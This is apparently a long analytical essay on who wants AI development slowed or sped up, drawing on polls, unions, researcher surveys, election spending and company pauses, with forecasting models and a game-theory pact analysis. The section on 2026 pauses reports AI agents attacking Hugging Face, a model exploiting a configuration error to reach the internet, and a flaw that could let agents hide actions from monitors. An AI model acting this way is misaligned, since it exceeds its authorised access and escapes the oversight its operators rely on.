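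People under 30 were more worried than people over 60. We would expect this if people hope AI medicine will extend their lives, since the young have more time to wait for it. But the young also have more working years to lose, which could explain their worry too.

### How the question changes the answer

Three other polls found similar views on slightly different subjects. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) presents the broadcaster's joint survey with the polling company YouGov. Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to choose between safety rules and speed, and the Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll on superhuman AI that autumn.

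| Poll and fieldwork | Adults | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 | The present pace of AI in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 | What should happen to AI development | Slow it down, but very few would stop it |
| Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 | Superhuman AI | 64%: not until it is proven safe, or never |
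| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 | Rules for safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |

Gallup's 80% may overstate support for delay, because the slower option was paired with safety and data security, which few people oppose. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for tighter rules, found that 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing it, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* That figure includes both people who want audits without a slowdown and people who want a halt. The AP-NORC wording is clearer, but people who answer "too fast" are complaining about the present, and may be thinking of chatbots in schools rather than the next training run.

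Most people in the CBS News poll wanted AI development to slow down and also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. These views are compatible if the United States is ahead and can give up part of its lead, or if China slows down too. When the AI Policy Institute asked what American companies should do if China refused to agree on a pace, 65% still wanted them to pace development.

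Answers to questions about jobs depend just as much on wording. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) collects several international survey results. In one survey, 65% of people expected AI to eliminate jobs and 43% expected it to create them, so some must have expected both. In another, 57% thought AI would replace their own job, but only 36% thought so in a third survey, which asked about the next five years. The surveys covered different countries, so the deadline may explain only part of the gap.

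All these answers come from people whom a pollster had just reminded of AI. At the 2026 midterms, more voters named corruption or the cost of living as a major factor in their choice than named AI. Theusch, for example, may well want slower AI but still choose a candidate based on the price of diesel.

### Work and creative work

Unions mostly want limits on how employers use AI. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars film studios from making writers use AI. American dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024, and their new contract bans fully automated terminals at East and Gulf Coast ports. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, backed California bills that would have required a trained person in every heavy driverless truck, but the governor vetoed them.

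These demands would slow deployment but would not directly restrict research. A laboratory could comply with all of them and still train larger models. They would affect research only by reducing revenue, because employers who cannot replace staff will pay less for AI. If such rules spread to most office work, a company with spending commitments like Anthropic's might struggle to pay for its computers.

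In the CBS News poll, worry about jobs was especially strong among people who wanted the government to restrict AI, and those who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. The causation could run either way, since people who dislike AI for other reasons will readily believe that it destroys jobs. Workers were more likely to think AI would make their own work easier than harder, even though they expected fewer jobs overall.

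Artists and writers object that companies have already trained models on their work without asking. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who led the audio team at the AI company Stability AI, resigned over this in November 2023. A year later he organised a statement against unlicensed training, which more than 10,000 people in the arts had signed by the time he published it. He also founded a nonprofit that certifies models whose developers obtained permission for their data. This suggests that he doesn't object to fast AI development as long as developers pay for the music they use.

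How much this demand would slow research depends on the remedy. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, for downloading pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on books was lawful but keeping a pirated library was not. The settlement is less than 0.2% of what Anthropic has committed to spend, so payments on that scale won't delay a model by much. A law requiring advance permission from every rights holder might delay models considerably, because developers would have to track down millions of people or train on far less text.

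### Power, neighbours and conscience

People who fear that AI will concentrate wealth and power in a few companies disagree about what to do about its pace. Some want licences and taxes, which would slow the leading companies. Others want developers to give their models away, which would weaken the leaders and speed up everyone else. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, worries that productivity gains may go only to organisations that can afford the most advanced models. Cheaper access would address that worry and also spread AI faster.

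Neighbours of data centres care least about when transformative AI arrives, but they could affect research more than the unions do. Data Center Watch, a research group, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opponents had helped to block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Companies train and run models on the same kinds of computers, so a shortage of sites would slow both research and deployment. But residents who object to noise or electricity bills may be content if the building moves to another county. A developer could also satisfy them without slowing down by building in the desert and paying for its own power station.

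Religious leaders have mostly asked for limits on how AI is used. In *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), the Vatican insists that people remain responsible for what AI does, including in weapons, medicine and work. Pope Leo XIV said soon after his election in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because AI, like the industrial revolution in Leo XIII's time, threatened human dignity and labour. But the Vatican also warns that people may commit idolatry by turning to AI as a substitute for God. That objection could extend to research, because a believer who objects to the godlike machines of de Garis's Cosmists would still object if the machines were proved safe.

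Another complaint is that nobody asked the public. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that the government was letting AI companies do whatever they want. Häggström goes further and demands the consent of most of the world's population. Taken literally, this would stop frontier research until there was a way to ask them, and an American referendum wouldn't be enough because it would leave out about 96% of humanity. But consent doesn't imply any particular speed, since a person whose only complaint was that nobody had asked would have to accept fast development if the majority voted for it.

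### What AI researchers prefer

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, asked a more careful question of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in pace would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes the worry about falling behind a rival, so a researcher who chose "slower" may still oppose a unilateral pause.

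The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 and 2024 were about evenly divided between wanting slower and faster progress, though they became a little less keen on speed. In October 2023, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. About 15% of those invited took part. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. This time 34% wanted slower progress, 29% the current speed and 34% faster progress, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account by Portfolio. The share wanting "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%.

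The response rate in the second survey was only 10%, with 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations. If researchers who wanted slower progress had been twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would have been about 20% rather than 34%. If they had been less likely to reply, their true share would have been above 34%. Grace and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates in 2023, but they compared groups by traits such as seniority, so they could not tell whether worried people replied more often. Staff of frontier developers are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less than they used to.

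Researchers' estimates of the danger poorly predict the speed they want. In the later survey, 51% put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or more. Even if that group included everyone who wanted slower progress, about one in six of all the researchers surveyed saw a risk of at least 10% and still didn't want to slow down. Like the developer who believes that time doesn't help, some of them may think a delay wouldn't change the risk.

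Their other worries resemble the public's. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Around 70% thought the same of growing inequality and of authoritarian rulers controlling their people, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open-ended question about their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a person can think a disaster quite possible and still usually worry about something else.

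Opinion may have moved since 2024. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt and a quarter preferred the present pace. A small majority therefore wanted a slowdown or a halt, but sampling error alone could shift that total by almost ten points in either direction, and the survey took place a few weeks after Coxon's resignation made headlines. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) adds that Cybernews counted anyone who had contributed to papers on AI, including papers without peer review, so its sample is broader than that of AI Impacts. Almost half of the researchers Cybernews surveyed expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

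### One sentence, many motives

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which more than 100,000 people have since signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". Unlike most of the unions' demands, it targets frontier research, and it would leave existing tools alone.

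The signers had little else in common. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had warned for years about losing control of AI. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, attacks the technology industry in the name of American workers. Susan Rice and Mike Mullen had held senior national security posts under Barack Obama. Paolo Benanti is a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. Prince Harry, his wife Meghan and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt also signed. Gordon-Levitt said he wanted AI that cures diseases and objected to AI that imitates people and preys on children.

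A short preamble helped bring the signers together by listing nearly every worry, from economic obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity to national security and extinction. As with the 2023 pause letter, a signature doesn't show which of these worries motivated the signer. At most, the signers share a belief that companies are trying to build something nobody has shown to be safe, and that they have no right to decide alone whether to build it.

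This agreement could last for as long as neither condition is met. If scientists came to agree that superintelligence was controllable, Stuart Russell, who signed, might be satisfied, since he described the proposal as simply a requirement for adequate safety measures. A worker who feared losing his job would not be, because even a perfectly controllable superintelligence could do it. The worker would have to rely on the second condition, public agreement, and the coalition would probably split over whether it had been met.

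Both conditions are vague. Nobody has said how large a majority counts as strong support, or in which countries. Scientists would also probably struggle to agree on the safety of a machine that nobody is allowed to build, unless they can learn enough from weaker ones. Russell might reply that engineers must show that a nuclear power station is safe before they switch it on. But engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands superintelligence, which is as much an argument for the prohibition as against it.

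### Who would lose by waiting

Delay would also hurt patients who would die before a cure arrived, consumers who would have had cheaper goods, and people in poorer countries, where the alternative to an AI doctor is often no doctor. Which of them it hurts depends on what slows down. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended software that reads chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, which is especially useful where there are few radiologists. A pause in frontier training would not take that software away, but strict limits on deployment might. A frontier pause would delay treatments that only more capable systems could find.

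Pollsters seem to have rarely asked seriously ill people how fast AI should go, but AIDS patients faced a similar choice about drugs. In October 1988 the campaign group ACT UP protested at the headquarters of the US Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental treatments. Six years later some of the same activists, by then in the Treatment Action Group, asked the agency not to rush the approval of the new drug saquinavir, because they wanted a larger trial to show whether it worked. Dying patients had good reason to want drugs quickly, but the case for speed is weaker for AI. A patient who takes an untested pill risks mainly his own life, while a faulty superintelligence would endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

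People in several developing countries are much more hopeful about AI than Americans are. Stanford University's *AI Index 2025* reports polling in which 83% of respondents in China, 80% in Indonesia and 77% in Thailand thought that products using AI did more good than harm, against 39% in the United States. This suggests that many of them would be sorry to wait, although the surveys were online, which in poorer countries means they reached mainly educated people in cities. The question was also about benefits rather than speed, and Americans in the CBS News poll wanted to slow AI down even though they expected it to help with medical discoveries. Poorer countries can also lose from haste. Well over a million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced services, and AI could take over much of that work.

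People who would lose from a delay are also less likely to speak up. Theusch knows that driverless trucks threaten his job, and he can join a union. A woman who will develop cancer in 2034, and whom earlier AI might have saved, doesn't know it yet, so she has no reason to campaign against delay. The demand for delay may therefore look stronger than the balance of interests justifies, although some people whom haste would harm don't know it yet either, such as students training for jobs that are about to vanish.

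In principle, those who gain from faster AI could compensate those who lose. Suppose a driverless truck saves its owner $90,000 a year and the driver it replaces earned $60,000. The owner could keep paying the driver his full wage and still be $30,000 better off. A driver who cared only about his income would then have no reason to oppose the truck, provided he believed the payments would continue. But once the trucks run without him, he can no longer strike to enforce them. He therefore has a reason to want delay until the law guarantees the payments, even if he would happily accept the deal.

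## Using motives to forecast the pace of development

A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive has to account for who has the power to act on their motives, and most published forecasts don't. A president who wants AI to arrive sooner can veto a law, whereas a truck driver who wants it later can do little about it.

The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, predicts when an "automated coder" will exist. This is an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date, by which he thinks an automated coder is as likely as not to exist, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explained that the group's dates assume progress "as fast as is technically feasible", so they make no allowance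 for governments slowing AI down. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this, because its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns while some forecasters were assuming there would be none.

A simplified version of their model shows what goes into such a date. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 once an automated coder exists. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes

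log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months,

which gives May 2028. Nothing in the calculation represents an election, a lawsuit or a frightened chief executive.

The group thinks a technical date is more informative than one that also includes guesses about slowdowns. A safety team that has to be ready for the earliest plausible date can use the technical date as it is. A school board planning for the most likely date also needs to know whether anyone will hold AI back, but it should add only slowdowns beyond the ordinary ones. The measured trend already includes delays from slow building permits and cautious managers, so counting them again would make the date too late.

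### From motives to probabilities

Adding the missing step takes five stages:

1. List the actors who could change the pace.
2. Estimate the pace each of them prefers, giving more weight to costly conduct than to statements.
3. Weight each preference by the actor's power, such as computing power, capital, a legal veto or staff who are hard to replace.
4. Note what would change the actor's mind.
5. Estimate the probability of slowdowns of particular lengths.

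The table applies the first four stages to December 2026. The last column is guesswork.

| Actor | Preferred pace | Power | What might change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Fast | Veto over federal laws until January 2029 | A disaster that voters blame on AI |
| Democrats in Congress | Slower, though they disagree about how | Hearings, subpoenas, spending bills | Job losses that voters blame on new rules |
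| Heads of leading developers | Mostly slower for everyone, but not at the cost of their own position | Can stop a training run immediately | Proof that rivals are stopping, or that they are not |
| Those developers' researchers | Divided | Rare skills | An accident, or the chance to sell their shares |
| Investors | Fast | Capital | Disappointing revenue |
| American states and towns | Fewer data centres | Building permits | Lower electricity bills |
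| China's leadership | Fast adoption across the economy | Its own companies and chips | A belief that whoever builds superintelligence first wins everything |

Preferences are harder to predict than technical trends. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the next few years. It came fairly close on the technology. In August 2026 the group judged that real progress had been about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. But it was wrong about what the Chinese government wanted. It had the government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing computing power by mid-2026, which the forecasters concede does not seem to have happened.

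The fifth stage depends on how many actors have to cooperate. A coordinated delay needs several of them at once, so a forecaster multiplies the probabilities. Suppose she gives a 50% chance that the leading developers and their governments will come to want a long delay, a 50% chance that they then agree on one, and an 80% chance that it then lasts two years. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%. A partial slowdown needs only one of several things to happen. Suppose she gives an 11% chance to each of three independent events: a court order, a shortage of sites for data centres, and an accident after which several companies stop. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%.

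A single actor with a veto therefore matters far more to the first estimate than to the second. If Trump's opposition lowered her first probability from 50% to 10%, the chance of a coordinated delay would fall from 20% to 4%. He would have much less influence over a judge or a town council.

### A worked example

With those invented figures, suppose that there is a 20% chance of a coordinated two-year delay and a separate 30% chance of a partial slowdown that makes AI arrive six months later. The expected delay is

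0.2 × 24 + 0.3 × 6 = 4.8 + 1.8 = 6.6 months.

If a technical forecast gave an expected date of 1 June 2030, the corrected date would be in mid-December. This date is an average over very different futures, which the next table shows, assuming the two events are independent.

| What happens | Chance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | None |
| Partial slowdown only | 24% | 6 months |
| Coordinated delay only | 14% | 24 months |
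| Both | 6% | 30 months |

In more than half of these futures, AI arrives exactly on the date in the technical forecast. The 6.6-month figure is useful for correcting an average date, but it isn't a reason to plan for a delay of exactly that length.

The answer is more sensitive to some inputs than to others. Here each input changes while the rest stay the same.

| Input | If halved | If doubled |
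|---|---|---|
| Chance or length of the coordinated delay | 4.2 months | 11.4 months |
| Chance or length of the partial slowdown | 5.7 months | 8.4 months |

A one-percentage-point change in the chance of a coordinated delay moves the expected date by about a week, while the same change in the chance of a partial slowdown moves it by less than two days. A forecaster with limited time should therefore spend most of it estimating the chance of a coordinated delay.

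Other assumptions can matter just as much. If developers save up chips during the two years and later recover half of the lost time, the total falls to 4.2 months. A delay also has to begin before AI arrives. With a 30% chance that AI arrives before an agreement is reached, the coordinated delay adds only 3.4 months, and the total is 5.2 months. Some motives lead people to speed AI up instead. A 10% chance of a crash programme that brings AI forward by a year would take 1.2 months off the original total.

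When only one developer pauses, the delay can't be longer than its lead over the next developer. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and pauses for six. The rival reaches the same point two months after the leader would have, so the pause delays that point by only two months. If the company in third place pauses, there may be no delay at all. A six-month pause could therefore justify moving a forecast back by anywhere from zero to six months.

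### Money, votes and vetoes

People without a veto can try to influence who holds one. Leading the Future, the fund that opposes strict AI laws, copied its method from the cryptocurrency industry. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026), which relies on an analysis by the Intercept, describes the method as raising a very large sum, punishing a few opponents, and giving money to allies and potential allies in both parties. Leading the Future's main opponent was Public First, a network that wants stricter rules. As of September, Public First's political fund had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was a leading donor to Leading the Future.

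Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Both totals are higher than ynet's, probably because the outlets counted different kinds of spending. But in both accounts, the supporters of regulation spent more.

Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed won, compared with 10 of the 17 that Public First backed. Many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats, so the comparison overstates its power. If each of the 48 had a 90% chance of winning without help, we would expect about 43 to win. Giving to likely winners can still buy access to them, but we can't tell from the election results whether it did.

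Total political spending by the technology industry is no better a guide. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side backed by crypto and AI funds had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning. But more than $64 million of that money was crypto industry spending on a single Senate race in Ohio, so the total is weak evidence about AI.

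Leading the Future had its clearest success in a New York primary in June. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million to help him. He might have lost anyway, but other legislators had reason to take notice. OpenAI's employees then protested so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the fund's only named Democratic donor, also distanced himself from it. A forecaster who didn't count employees among the actors would have missed the effect of their protest.

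*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely kept out of the general election. According to HR NEWS, only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. One exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future's allies spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, by different counts, on a Republican senator who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points. Leading the Future also spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then backed state AI rules that the fund's donors oppose.

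Democrats won both houses of Congress. On election night they seemed likely to have as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Most laws need 60 votes in the Senate, so with those numbers Democrats would need four Republican senators to pass a bill. Overriding a president's veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

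Federal limits on AI would be difficult to enact. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that two House Democrats want the new Congress to take up a pause on advanced AI from its first day, while Trump says he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence". An investment strategist quoted in The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) expects Trump to veto any national moratorium on data centres immediately. Democrats also disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore predicts hearings and demands for documents early in 2027, and says many bills may not become law before the 2028 elections. It also says Congress is now much less likely to override the states' own AI laws.

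The election should therefore raise a forecaster's estimate of public scrutiny a good deal, but her estimate of a federal slowdown before 2029 only slightly. Campaign money changes these estimates less than the vetoes do. AI regulation can't pass without 60 senators, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so a fund that wants no new law needs to keep only 41 senators on its side.

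Blocking data centres is a more direct way to slow AI, since states and towns can refuse permits without the president's approval. Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American capacity. If capacity would otherwise have doubled at a steady rate over a year, and the bans stopped 45% of the additions throughout, capacity would end the year about five and a half months behind schedule. That is close to the partial slowdown in the worked example. The effect on AI itself would probably be smaller, since companies could build elsewhere. Revell (2026) reports in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that analysts expect spending on AI to stay robust in 2027.

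### Pledges and pauses since 2023

The companies' own record gives the method its first test.

| Event | Motive that predicts it | Most that it could have delayed the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| No pause after the open letter of March 2023 | Profit and rivalry | No delay |
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, February 2026 | Rivalry | No delay |
| OpenAI and Anthropic suspend some training, August 2026 | Fear of losing control, or of lawsuits | A few weeks |
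| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, September 2026 | The same | 11 days |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The same | Unclear |
| Anthropic postpones training its next model, November 2026 | Fear of losing control | Six weeks or more |

The signers of the 2023 letter had fame and expertise but controlled very little of the computing power. A forecast that weighted each group's wishes by its power would have predicted that the letter would not get what it asked for, whatever its effect on public attention. In April 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. For a while, OpenAI may have been doing roughly what the letter asked, but for its own reasons, and an observer could have mistaken this for agreement.

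Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise required almost no sacrifice at the time because its models were far from that point. By February 2026 they were much more capable, rivals were close behind, and Anthropic withdrew the promise, citing the competition. Estimating how much the company would lose by pausing once its models reached that point would have produced a better forecast than treating the pledge as a measure of its fear, which implied that it would keep its promise.

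The pauses of 2026 followed accidents. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of that month that it had paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, and the company resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

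A company driven only by rivalry would not have paused. One that feared losing control would pause until the danger was under control. One concerned about profit would also pause, but only briefly, because a company whose agents break into other people's systems can expect lawsuits and lost customers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

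How the pause ended is slightly more informative. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found an exploit that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws affecting the safeguards on its products, but three weeks after training resumed, they still had not verified the repairs. A company that thought only about the danger would probably have waited for that verification before resuming training.

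OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed three weeks earlier. Anyone forecasting in mid-October from public information could have assumed that training was still paused. Outsiders often learn late that a pause has begun or ended, so forecasters who react to each announcement will sometimes adjust their dates for a pause that is already over.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's revenue was falling short of its targets that autumn, so the wish for quick sales predicted a launch. Fear of an accident and concern for the company's reputation both predicted the decision to shelve it. That decision was probably expensive, which makes it decent evidence of motive, but it may have had no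 effect on when transformative AI arrives, because a company can withhold a model from customers and still use it to help build the next one.

A forecaster who concluded from the events of February that rivalry always outweighs other motives at Anthropic would have been wrong in November, when the company postponed its next model without waiting for anyone else. Since February, AI agents had attacked real targets, Anthropic had raised more than $100 billion, and its leaders had begun to hope that a law would bind their competitors too. The fourth stage of the procedure accounts for such changes.

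The record fits the rule that a leading developer will stop briefly after something goes wrong, or to set an example when it would lose little by doing so, but will not give up its position for long. Because this rule was made to fit past events, a fair test needs a prediction made in advance. The rule predicts that in 2027 no leading developer will voluntarily stop frontier training for more than three months while its rivals carry on. If one does, forecasters should take unilateral pauses much more seriously than the record so far suggests.

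By early December 2026 the developers had still not announced a joint delay. Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of the chance that one will begin. After n trials without a success, the chance of success in the next trial is 1/(n + 2). If the years from 2023 to 2026 count as four trials, the chance of a coordinated delay beginning in 2027 is one in six, and the chance by the end of 2028 is two in seven, or 29%. This is compatible with the 20% in the worked example. But the rule assumes an even chance before any evidence, which is a high starting estimate for a delay, and four years are very little evidence.

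### How motives distort forecasts

People who forecast AI have motives too. The best-known suspicion is that they predict it will arrive just in time to save them from dying. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT, collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers. She found that the dates matched the years the predictors would turn seventy, but she did not keep the data. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, turned the idea into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), named after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. The law holds that most of the favourable predictions people make about future technology fall within their own lifetimes.

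Kelly gathered his own list of predictions about the singularity. In half of them, the predictor could expect to see it if he lived to 100. This is weak support for the law, because anyone aged 30 who expects the singularity within 70 years would fit, and so would Ray Kurzweil, who will be 97 in the year he forecast. The stronger form of the law, that people put the date just before their own death, is easier to disprove.

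Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested the stronger form on a database of predictions going back to the 1950s. Of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, they kept the 55 for which they could estimate when the predictor would die. Only 12 of these (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected death, about 17% would have fallen in that range by chance. A second test had a similar result. If people put AI at the end of their lives, a 30-year-old would place it about fifty years away and a 70-year-old about ten, so age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. In a version of the same data the correlation is −0.017, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, so age makes almost no difference.

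The law therefore seems to be false for human-level AI, though it may still hold for the predictions Maes collected. AI Impacts points out that mind uploading and the singularity might save a person from death fairly directly, while a machine only as clever as a human would not. So the test doesn't rule out wishful forecasting by people who hope superintelligence will cure ageing, who are the most open to that suspicion.

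Armstrong and Sotala instead found that more than a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, regardless of when they were made. One explanation is that predicting AI in about twenty years can help a researcher attract funding and students now, and the researcher will have retired before anyone can prove the date wrong. The data can't show whether this is the reason, because people may also say twenty years when they think something is possible but have no idea how to do it.

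Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, mistakenly, that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had reached their dates rather than whether they were experts. They both agreed. When Armstrong sorted the predictors again, 54% of the dates from researchers working on AGI were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. Each group contained few predictions, but we would expect a difference like this if people who think AGI is near choose to work on it. This kind of selection can bias a whole field even if every member is honest, and *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a guide to Bostrom's book, describes it as a worse problem than the Maes-Garreau law.

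Commercial motives now matter more than the fear of death, because the best data on AI progress come from companies that sell AI. One of Kokotajlo's sources for coding uplift is an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026, in which staff estimated the uplift at a factor of 4 on average. METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, but thinks its result is too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settled on 2. The table shows the simple model's results for these figures, with a doubling every five months.

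| Uplift today | Source | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo | 21 |
| 1.2 | Top of METR's range | 33 |

Choosing a different source to believe moves the date by about 20 months, three times as much as the slowdowns in the worked example. Bias distorts the estimated growth rate less. If Anthropic's staff always report uplift minus one at twice its true value, the reported figure still doubles as quickly as the true one. A forecaster can therefore trust a biased source's trend more than its level, unless she thinks the exaggeration is growing, as it might before a share sale.

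People who sell AI and people who warn about it both have reasons to forecast that transformative AI will arrive soon. A company raising money wants investors to believe it is close, and a nonprofit that campaigns against it will find donors more easily if they believe the same. Averaging the two groups' forecasts will not cancel the bias, because both lean in the same direction. Lobbyists who oppose regulation have the opposite incentive, because a law seems less urgent if the danger is decades away.

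AI Impacts suggests testing for wishful thinking by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. But pessimists who want their warnings heeded also have an incentive to give early dates, which could hide the effect. A better test would compare what the same people say to different audiences. If an executive tells investors that AI will transform the economy by 2028 but signs a fifteen-year lease on an ordinary office for a thousand programmers, the lease is probably closer to what she believes.

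The AI Futures Project has some protection against these biases because it publishes its estimates and grades its old predictions. It also forecasts dates close enough that errors will show within a few years, which someone protecting a career would avoid. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of extrapolation, based on coding uplift, revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs to all three, so a belief that AI is near could have biased them all in the same direction. The group says its forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, except for one who did look, and accepts that it may have favoured its existing views without noticing. If three people with different motives had reached the same date separately, that would be much better evidence than one person reaching it by three methods.

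## Using motives to judge whether a coordinated delay is feasible

Whether rival developers could keep to a coordinated delay depends on what each would do if it knew the others were holding back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes their position in the summer of 2026 as a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if they all slow down, but a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will too. A side that slows alone does badly in both games, so the fear of slowing alone that Axios reports doesn't show which game the developers are playing. The answer depends on how much each developer wants to win and how much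 it fears a catastrophe.

### A pact between two developers

Suppose two equally capable developers agree to go slowly. Each values winning at W and would lose D in a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 5% if both go slowly and 20% if either one races. These figures are invented, but the essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that safety research takes time even if AI does most of it, which is a reason to expect some such gap. If there is no catastrophe, a developer that races alone wins the whole prize. If both race or both go slowly, each expects half.

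| One developer's choice | The other goes slowly | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 0.95 × W/2 − 0.05D | −0.2D |
| Race | 0.8W − 0.2D | 0.8 × W/2 − 0.2D |

A developer that is certain of its rival's restraint will keep the pact if

0.475W − 0.05D > 0.8W − 0.2D,

which means that 0.15D has to exceed 0.325W, or that D has to be more than about 2.2 times W. The next table sets W at 100 and compares a developer on each side of that line.

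| Outcome for one developer | D = 100 | D = 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 42.5 | 22.5 |
| It races alone | 60 | −20 |
| Both race | 20 | −60 |
| It goes slowly alone | −20 | −100 |

When D is 100, a developer that cheats while its partner keeps the agreement raises its payoff from 42.5 to 60, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When D is 500, cheating turns a gain of 22.5 into a loss of 20, so the developer would much rather keep the agreement too. But in both columns, a developer whose rival is racing does 40 points better by racing too, because going slowly alone would give up its half of the prize and leave the risk at 20%.

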